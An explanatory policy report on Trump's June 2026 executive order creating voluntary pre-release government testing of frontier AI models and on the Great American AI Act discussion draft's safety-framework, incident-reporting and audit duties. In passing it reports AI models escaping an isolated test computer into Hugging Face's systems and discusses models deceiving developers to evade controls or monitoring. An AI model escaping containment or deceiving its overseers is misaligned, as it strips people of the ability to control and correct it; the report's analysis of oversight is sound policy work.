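# The Great American AI Act draft and Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI

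## What are the two documents, and why did they appear in the same week?

On Tuesday, June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ("the order"), which set up a voluntary process for the government to test the most capable AI models before their developers release them. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act ("the draft"), which would put legal duties on the largest developers and suspend some state laws. Both texts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and so affect the same few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those companies' obligations to the government, and who has the authority to impose them, depend partly on how the order and the draft interact.

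### An order and a draft

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the agencies of the executive branch. A president can use one to set priorities, assign tasks and set deadlines without waiting for Congress, but not to appropriate money, or to put new duties on private companies unless an existing statute gives that power. The closing section of Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to act within existing law and available funds, and gives nobody a right to sue the government. Trump told the agencies to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to warrant early government access, and to design a framework for developers who choose to give it. Orders are also easy to undo. Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 lasted until Trump's first day back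 in office, January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of the tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's.

A discussion draft is bill text that its sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing it. It has no legal force. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) leaves the bill number and committee name blank. To become law, it would have to be introduced, pass the House and the Senate, and normally be signed by the president. It could then do what the order cannot by requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits, with fines for those that don't comply. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026) lists two Republicans and two Democrats who joined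 the sponsors in releasing it. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026).

A statute can also preempt state laws, which means displacing those on the same matter, because under the Constitution federal law prevails where the two conflict. The draft would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while the order has no such clause. By June 2026, California, New York and Illinois had already passed laws on frontier AI safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named all three among the laws the bill would "federalize".

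### Mythos and the government's testing office

The order's history starts with an Anthropic announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). On April 7, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

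Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Its stated goal was to let users deploy models of this class at scale once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

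Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). But the think tank IFP found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks later.

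The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested frontier models for the federal government. It sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and shifted its focus to national security risks and foreign AI. CAISI cannot compel companies to hand over models and works through voluntary agreements. Under early agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. CAISI also tests Chinese models and has published the results, including evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. Kahn (2026) points out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to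 classified information or the advanced cybersecurity skills found in parts of the national security establishment.

CAISI is a small office. Its budget is usually given as about $15 million, but Congress appropriated only $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole, according to a letter from House members (2026). IFP says the rest comes from a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, in a budget written before Mythos appeared. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's own AI Action Plan.

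Among other things, officials fought that spring over whether CAISI would keep its leading role. The Commerce Department wanted to keep model testing, and the intelligence agencies wanted it too. In May, CAISI staff were told without explanation to take down a web page about new testing agreements days after it went up, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The executive order mostly favored the security agencies. It lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decide which models qualify, gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through NIST, and does not mention CAISI. Later in June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its test findings, after reports that it had been ordered to stop (Sen. Budd's office, 2026).

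### The signing that Trump called off

Most of what the public knows about the argument inside the administration comes from unnamed officials and industry sources. Their accounts agree on the outline of the argument, but less on who won which points.

Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, favored a voluntary arrangement that would let the government see new models first. The Irish site TechCentral.ie places them in a middle camp and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the "AI hawks", who worried more about abuse of the technology and about China getting hold of it. Bessent also thought National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system, according to Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*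 (2026) reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

The main opponent, venture capitalist David Sacks, had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in late March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He had allies at the National Economic Council, including its deputy director, Ryan Baasch. Semafor reports that staff in Vice President JD Vance's office were also receptive. But the economic council's director, Kevin Hassett, had suggested in May that new models might go through a process like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. Wiles and Sacks objected, and Hassett retreated, saying that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs."

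Trump was scheduled to sign the order on Thursday, May 21, with technology executives present. That version let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. But according to press accounts cited by Kahn, he told Trump that voluntary vetting would in effect be a licensing regime, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Trump called off the ceremony when some guests were already traveling. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of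 the American lead over China.

One industry source asked Axios why the Treasury, rather than another department, should lead on software flaws. It was also unclear whether a 90-day hold would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, working with Bessent and Cairncross, with reviving the order within two weeks. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that models would only get more powerful and that it could not put the matter off forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks on the phone. Trump concluded that a 30-day period had enough industry support and approved it that night. Aides drafted the final language on Tuesday morning, and he signed the order that day without a ceremony.

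The only clear change from the delay was the cut from 90 days to 30. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, compared the May text with the signed one and found them nearly identical. Both made participation voluntary and included a clause ruling out mandatory government licensing of new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the May version as stricter and reports that Sacks and Baasch pushed for the licensing clause. Lennett's comparison is better evidence because it uses the texts themselves, and WIRED's officials also described few substantive changes. Sacks may well have won the licensing clause, but it was already in the order before May 21. Axios adds that some participants, whom it doesn't name, wanted testing to be mandatory.

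The 30-day period in the order ends on the date a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which are organizations that receive it before everyone else. Several news reports described it instead as the 30 days before public release.

### Did the White House and the sponsors coordinate?

No public evidence shows that the sponsors planned the draft's release around the order, and the timing makes it hard to see how they could have. White House aides had told companies to expect a signature eventually but could not give a date. Every page of the draft has a print stamp of 9:26 a.m. on June 2, and aides were still writing the order's final language that morning. The Associated Press story on the signing, O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), has a time stamp of 1:35 p.m. The sponsors had two more days before they released the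 draft on Thursday, so they could have chosen that day in response to the order, though no source reports that they did. Their press release does not mention the order.

The draft also builds on older bills that came out of the bipartisan House AI Task Force, which Obernolte co-chaired. He was already sponsoring a bill to write CAISI into law when he said it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The draft would authorize $100 million a year. Roll Call called the draft "long-expected". Earlier that week, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

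Even so, the two sides probably had some contact. Baasch had worked with Sacks and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, to promote federal preemption of state AI laws on Capitol Hill, and preemption is in the draft. Sharing that aim falls well short of having a joint plan. White House support for the rest of the draft was doubtful. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as skeptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies. Most likely, Mythos forced the timing of the order, and the bill was already on its way and happened to arrive in the same week.

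### Timeline, April to December 2026

- April 7: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits access to selected organizations.
- May 21: Trump calls off the signing of the order's 90-day version.
- June 2: Trump signs the order, with the period cut to 30 days.
- June 4: Obernolte and Trahan release the draft.
- June 5: Trump issues a related memorandum on the use of AI for national security, NSPM-11.
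- June: Anthropic withdraws models from all its users rather than risk breaching a new government restriction, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* recounts.
- July 2: The order's first deadlines fall due, including the one for a Treasury-led clearinghouse on software flaws.
- July 23: House members introduce the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which carries forward the draft's rules for frontier developers.
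- August 1: The deadline arrives for agencies to design the voluntary testing framework.
- October 6: Anthropic opens a three-tier program that gives qualifying security professionals access to its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5.1 among them.
- Early December: Congress has enacted neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act.

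## What does the executive order tell agencies to do?

*Executive Order 14409* (2026) takes up three pages in the Federal Register. After a statement of policy, section 2 gives agencies a month to strengthen the defenses of government computers and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3 gives them two months to arrange early access to new AI models. Section 4 briefly covers prosecutions. All the deadlines run from June 2.

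### Section 2: defending computer systems

Most of the section 2 tasks were due by July 2. Some are worded so loosely that it would be hard to show an agency had failed to do them. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for classified and military networks, must "prioritize" the defense of those networks by taking "appropriate and expeditious action". The Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War, must do the same for its own systems. The Office of Management and Budget must determine whether any existing grant programs have money for applicants building AI tools that detect software flaws. The Office of Personnel Management had until August 1 to expand hiring pathways for cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruiting program.

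The order directed CISA to issue guidance within 30 days, including binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey. These measures had to speed up the defense of civilian government systems and expand programs that provide AI-enabled defensive tools. They also had to help others get such tools, including state and local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, that help could include access to covered frontier models, the order's term for models with cyber capabilities above a classified threshold. The timetable is odd because agencies had until August 1, a month after CISA's deadline, to determine that threshold.

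Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told a conference that directives implementing this part of the order would come soon and would include requirements on managing vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reported. On June 10, eight days after the signing, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Agencies must now rank flaws by four criteria, according to CyberScoop: whether the flaw affects a publicly exposed system, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, whether the exploit gives control of the system, and whether anyone has already used it in a real attack. If a flaw meets all four criteria, agencies must fix it within three days. They can put off fixing less dangerous flaws.

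The announcement from CISA (2026) does not mention the order. It describes the directive as merging and improving two older ones, so CISA had probably started work on it before June. But Andersen's remarks and the timing link the directive to the order, and the law firm Wiley also treats it as a follow-up in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The directive cannot bind hospitals or banks, although CISA recommends the approach to any organization. There is less evidence on the AI tools. Andersen promised that CISA would roll out access to AI platforms for federal agencies within days. By then, the agency had lost more than a thousand staff, including experts in AI security.

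### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

The Treasury had the largest task in section 2. It had to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" by July 2, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI models have led to more reports of software flaws than maintainers can easily sort and fix. The clearinghouse has to keep teams from scanning the same code, look for flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which matter most, and get patches to those who need them. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

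About a week after the deadline, a commentary in CyberScoop still described the clearinghouse as a future project. The administration launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The launch came twelve days after the deadline, but the Treasury may still have met it, because the order required the department to form a clearinghouse, not to announce one. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking flaws, but did not say when that work began.

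Gold Eagle feeds reports of software flaws into VINCE, an older platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. People who find flaws can use VINCE to warn the software's makers privately and give them time to prepare a fix. On August 14, CISA and the Treasury released software that checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens a VINCE case for those that qualify, as Jamison explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). A team of government and industry engineers then ranks the flaws and works on fixes, a senior official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official added that commercial models such as Anthropic's Mythos would help look for flaws.

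A month after the launch, the experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that Gold Eagle could do all of this. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, said the government can coordinate scanning only among those who join, while researchers around the world scan whatever they like. She also thought the institute had too few analysts for a program of this size, and warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor saw no need for the clearinghouse, because private companies were coping well and Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws.

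The Treasury's leading role also drew objections. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which helps explain the choice, but the department, unlike CISA and the Carnegie Mellon team, has no history of working with the researchers and programmers who find and fix flaws.

Dan Lorenc of the software security firm Chainguard thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Officials know which industries hostile states and criminal gangs are targeting, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually doesn't, and could use advice on which flaws to fix first. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after the exploits. Gold Eagle looks able to run a warning and advice service with what it has, but probably can't coordinate the discovery and repair of flaws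 across all critical infrastructure.

The White House said that Gold Eagle runs on existing authorities and resources, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funds for it. Gold Eagle also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats and was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The official who briefed reporters in July said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Wiley's lawyers suggested that contracts with participants might provide some of the same protection.

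### Section 3: early access to new models

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until August 1 to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to the models that do best on the test. The three agencies had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST.

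The test is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring and comparing models. The order leaves the choice of tasks to the agencies and gives no numbers. The agencies must assess models, decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model, and share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". They must also maintain the benchmark, so the threshold can change as models improve. Whether a model qualifies doesn't depend on its size or cost, or on its developer's revenue, so a small company's model would qualify if it could hack well enough.

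Before deciding on the threshold, the NSA director must consult others in the Defense Department, as well as the national cyber director, the science adviser and CISA. The director doesn't have to consult the Treasury or NIST, although both have a role in the rest of section 3. The order gives the director the decision with the phrase "such a determination", which follows a clause about where the threshold should lie. The wording doesn't make it quite clear whether the director must also rule on each model. In practice, setting the threshold and ruling on models are hard to separate, since only people with clearance can see the threshold.

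Secrecy makes sense for such a test because hostile governments could learn from it, and developers could train their models to score well or badly on it. But secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to predict whether its next model will qualify, and it prevents outsiders from judging whether the NSA has set the threshold too high or too low. A White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies could run the tests themselves, but the order provides only for sharing the results with them where appropriate.

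The framework must offer developers three options. While a model is still in development, a company could ask the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with anyone else. The company could also work with the government to choose the trusted partners, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure. Anthropic picked its own partners for Mythos in April. The framework would give officials a say in choosing partners, but the order sets no criteria for the choice and no procedure for settling disagreements.

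The order does not specify what "access" means. Testers might query the model over the internet as a customer would, or they might receive its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They might get a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, which would let them learn much more about what it can do. The order requires "appropriate" protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insider leaks. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies would get closer help with security from the government, but might also face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

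The 30 days end at the planned release to "other trusted partners", not at public release. The Congressional Research Service's report first quotes the order correctly but later mistakenly describes a review "before public release".

The difference affects who sees a model first. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on October 1, and to everyone on November 15. Under the order, the government could have it from September 1, a month before the partners. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, the government's access would start on October 16, two weeks after the partners got the model. A model held back from the public, like Mythos Preview, would have no public release date to count from.

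The order also lets the developer decide how long to wait between giving partners access and releasing to the public, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than 30 days or only slightly longer. If a developer skips the partner stage, the text gives no clear date from which to count the 30 days.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still meet the order's terms. Industry representatives had argued that the 90 days in the canceled May version would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to find the risks, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, and major developers might decline to take part.

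### Licensing and prosecutions

Section 3(c), which David Sacks and his allies had pushed for, reads in part, "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new AI models. The clause covers the models' development, publication, release and distribution. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority to require developers to get permission.

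Section 3(c) is a rule for interpreting section 3, not a general ban on licensing. If another law lets an agency restrict a model, the agency keeps that power, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The White House fact sheet leaves out the words "in this section", which makes the assurance sound broader. The distinction mattered within weeks, when the government's security concerns led Anthropic to take two models offline, according to The Record. Congress could also create a licensing system by statute, regardless of the order.

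Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit further crimes while doing so. Its examples include using AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to get data illegally for a criminal purpose. The section names existing laws on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud. It creates no new crime, which only Congress could do. It sets no deadline and doesn't mention the companies that make AI.

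### What the order leaves out

The testing arrangement covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that might escape its operators' control, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also very good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from the concerns of Biden's order, such as whether AI systems act in line with human values, to protecting AI and other systems from attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly reads the order as governing AI through cybersecurity, national security and procurement rather than a regulatory regime.

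The order imposes no duties on developers, and so no penalties. They do not have to report their models to the government, test them for dangerous abilities or fix what the testers find. If officials discover during the 30 days that a model can hack into power stations, section 3 gives them no power to delay its release, but they can warn the developer and use what they learn to protect the systems at risk. The agencies do not have to publish the framework, the test results or the names of the companies that take part.

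Trump would have needed a new statute to fill some of these gaps, but others were his choice, including the narrow focus on hacking and the lack of any publication requirement. He could have told the same agencies to test volunteered models for biological risks as well, and to publish a summary of the results.

### NSPM-11, the national security memorandum

On June 5, three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on the military and intelligence agencies' use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces a Biden-era memorandum. It does not mention the order, but the Congressional Research Service treats some of its tasks as support for the order's aims. NSPM-11 is mainly about how the government buys and uses AI models, while the order is mainly about testing them.

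The memorandum calls on agencies to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial systems for national security work, ensure that those systems are reliable and controllable, and be accountable for using them lawfully. Agencies had until early October to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. By the same date, the Defense Department, the NSA and others had to form partnerships with willing companies to protect AI technology from theft, including distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The NSA and the director of national intelligence also had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security uses. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, which the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought might radically change the American approach to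 warfare with AI.

Unlike the order, NSPM-11 includes a sanction for companies. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of these policies is that no supplier should be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to switch off or significantly change an AI system that the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, and must report each exception to two of the president's senior advisers.

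This gives officials some leverage over AI companies that sell to the military or the intelligence agencies. A developer that declined to offer its next model for early testing would not violate the order. But the memorandum also has a policy of making the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay", and a company with defense contracts might wonder whether repeated refusals would count against it.

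## What would the draft require of frontier developers?

The draft would put legal duties on frontier developers whether or not they sell to the government or volunteer for testing. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists these duties under Title I, the first of four parts. The largest companies would have to publish a plan for preventing disasters, follow it, and hire a licensed auditor to check it twice a year. Smaller frontier developers would have to publish information about new models and report dangerous incidents. Most companies that only use AI would have none of these duties, as McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out.

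### Which companies and risks the draft covers

In the draft, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Above $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer", and only companies of that size face the heaviest duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would all qualify.

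The draft's revenue threshold is a poor guide to danger because it would exempt a laboratory with no products from reporting and audit duties, however powerful its models. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a detailed reading of the draft on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Ilya Sutskever's start-up Safe Superintelligence, which has raised more than $3 billion and could train a frontier model without telling anyone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws in California, New York and Illinois have no revenue floor for ordinary frontier developers. Trahan told Hendrix in June that the sponsors were still evaluating the threshold. The FRONTIER Act later kept a revenue test and added one based on AI spending.

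The computing threshold could also go out of date. If training becomes more efficient, a model could match the capabilities of today's frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations. From January 1, 2028, CAISI would have to recommend each year whether to update the main definitions, and the secretary of commerce could change them by regulation.

The draft defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, Roll Call reports. It drops the state laws' condition that the harm come from a single incident. If a model helped with twenty separate poisonings that killed three people each, the 60 deaths could meet the draft's definition but not the states'.

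Under the draft, a critical safety incident has occurred when someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, the developer's safeguards fail, or the developer loses control of the model. Unlike the state laws, the draft does not require that anyone has been hurt. But it leaves out a case that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer would have to report such deception only if it also amounted to a failed safeguard or a loss of control.

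### What developers would have to do

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Within a year of enactment, with a review at least every year |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers | Before release or at the same time |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
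| Hire a licensed auditor | Large frontier developers | Within a year of enactment, then every six months |
| Not retaliate against whistleblowers | All AI companies | No expiry date |

The "frontier AI framework" is a company's own plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must explain which abilities the company treats as dangerous and how the company tests for them, reduces the risk, and decides whether to release a model. It must also cover the security of model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Covering internal use matters because developers often use a model themselves before they sell it, and rules that applied only from release would not cover that period.

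The draft would legally require a company to follow the framework it publishes. If the framework requires a particular safeguard before a model with certain abilities is released, releasing the model without that safeguard would break the law. But companies write their own frameworks, so their lawyers would have good reason to promise as little as possible. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, whose published framework under California's similar law describes its practices only in brief and general terms.

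Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set rules for the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and model reports. California's law includes no such power. If the department wrote demanding rules, it could reject a framework like xAI's as too thin. Companies would have to publish any material change to a framework within 30 days. They would also have to review the framework every year, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that they could leave it unchanged.

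The reports on new models would contain mostly basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on them. They would also describe the developer's risk assessments, any part outsiders played in them, and the steps the developer took to reduce the risks. A substantial modification of an existing model would require a new report. Developers could black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

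A developer could publish the report on the day it released the model, leaving nobody outside the company time to react. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* suggests borrowing from antitrust law, under which merging companies notify the government and then wait 30 days. The same analysis found that the required paperwork doesn't tie the model a company assessed to the one it released. A company could test one version and ship another without the records showing it. The post-audit report must include the auditor's phone number but doesn't have to include anything that identifies the model. Registering a digital fingerprint of the tested weights would fix this at little cost.

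Developers would have to report incidents to CAISI within 15 days of discovering them, the same deadline as in California. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours. For an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline would be 24 hours. Summaries of the draft differ on who would receive that report: Trahan's office implies that it goes to CAISI, while ArentFox Schiff says it goes to a law enforcement agency. State attorneys general could also choose to receive incident reports. CAISI would have to set up confidential channels for the public to report incidents and for large developers to report catastrophic risks from their own use of their models.

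Under the draft, the public might learn little about safety incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated computer and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That would count as a critical safety incident because safeguards failed and OpenAI lost control of the models. The draft would have required OpenAI to report it confidentially to CAISI within 15 days. It would not have required OpenAI to stop using the models or tell the public anything, though OpenAI did voluntarily publish an account of what happened.

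### Whistleblowers

Section 113 would bar AI companies of any size from retaliating against employees or contractors who report a violation of federal AI law. It would also protect former employees and people who report a problem only to their supervisor. A worker who sued would need to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A worker who won could get the job back and receive double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, including one that sends disputes to private arbitration.

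These are strong protections for a narrow group of people. An engineer who discovered that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be protected for telling the government only if the company had also broken a federal law on AI. Bullock calls this a serious defect, because legal research could put the public at risk. A bill from Republican Senator Chuck Grassley would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody had broken the law. California already protects workers who report illegal conduct, and most of the relevant employees work there, so the federal version would add little for them. The Cato Institute prefers the narrow rule, since a disgruntled employee could use a broader one to avoid being fired.

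The other duties in Title I would give workers more violations to report under section 113, the whistleblower section. For example, a company that ignored its own framework would be violating federal law, and section 113 would protect a worker who reported it. The framework rules would expire after three years, while section 113 would remain in force but cover fewer violations.

### The auditors

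Section 112 would create independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors licensed by CAISI. Each large frontier developer would choose and hire one. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes two years of work on this approach. Illinois also requires outside audits but does not license the auditors.

CAISI would have to write regulations on how an organization qualifies for a license, what an audit must include, and how auditors avoid conflicts of interest and disclose their funding. It could revoke a license if an auditor lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules.

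A developer would have to give its auditor access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and whatever else the audit reasonably needs, though it could insist on security measures to protect trade secrets. Such access would be a large change from current practice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI today, unlike audits in more established industries, do not draw extensively on non-public information.

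The auditor would check whether the company obeys the law and follows its own framework. It would then judge whether the framework, the company's internal controls and its risk monitoring are adequate. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists the dangers the auditor would consider, which are cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over a model. The legal test is whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that it has reduced the model's catastrophic risks enough for the expected benefits to outweigh them.

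Each audit report would go to the director of CAISI and any state attorney general who had asked for these reports. It would have to describe the auditor's methods, the materials it reviewed, any limits on its work, and any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" it found. The director could order an extra audit after an incident or a major change to a model. If a model later showed unexpected abilities that cast doubt on an earlier finding, the auditor might have to send a supplementary report. Auditors could refer violations to the US attorney general or participating state attorneys general, and would have to do so if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper.

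If an audited model caused losses, the victims could not sue the auditor unless it had engaged in willful misconduct. The sponsors' summary does not explain this immunity. A likely reason is that a single disaster could cost billions of dollars, far more than a small audit firm could pay or insure against, so few firms would take the work without protection. But a careless auditor would have little to fear from the courts. The threat of losing its license would have to deter carelessness instead, which makes CAISI's supervision more important.

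Sections 111 and 112, which contain the framework, reporting and audit rules, would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. If the draft had become law at the end of 2026, the first audits would have been due by the end of 2027 and the rules would have lapsed at the end of 2029. Each company would have gone through about five audits, the last of them around the time the rules expired.

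### CAISI's new powers and budget

Section 102 would establish CAISI by law, under a director appointed by the secretary of commerce. The Commerce Department could no longer rename the office or change its mission on its own, as it did in 2025. Bullock reads the draft as taking CAISI out of NIST, which does not regulate companies, and making it a separate regulator. CAISI would still write voluntary standards and test American and foreign models. It would also license the auditors, brief Congress on the incident reports it received, and point out where it lacked the legal authority to do its job.

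The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, and the office could also collect fees from auditors and large frontier developers. Trahan called this a tenfold increase, though it is less than seven times the $15 million she cited. The sum is above IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs, but that estimate did not cover licensing auditors. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law. Trahan acknowledged that she and Obernolte would have to secure that money.

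CAISI could hire technical experts quickly and pay them more than the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, allows. AI companies pay far more than the government does, so without this power the office might struggle to hire people who can judge the quality of an audit.

The system's success would depend heavily on the Commerce Department, which would write many of the rules. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that the White House told Congress in March not to create a "new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The draft arguably respects this, because CAISI already exists, but it would give the office regulatory powers it has never had.

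### How much would a violation cost?

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The same daily maximum applies to a company that fails to hire an auditor, withholds records or makes material misrepresentations.

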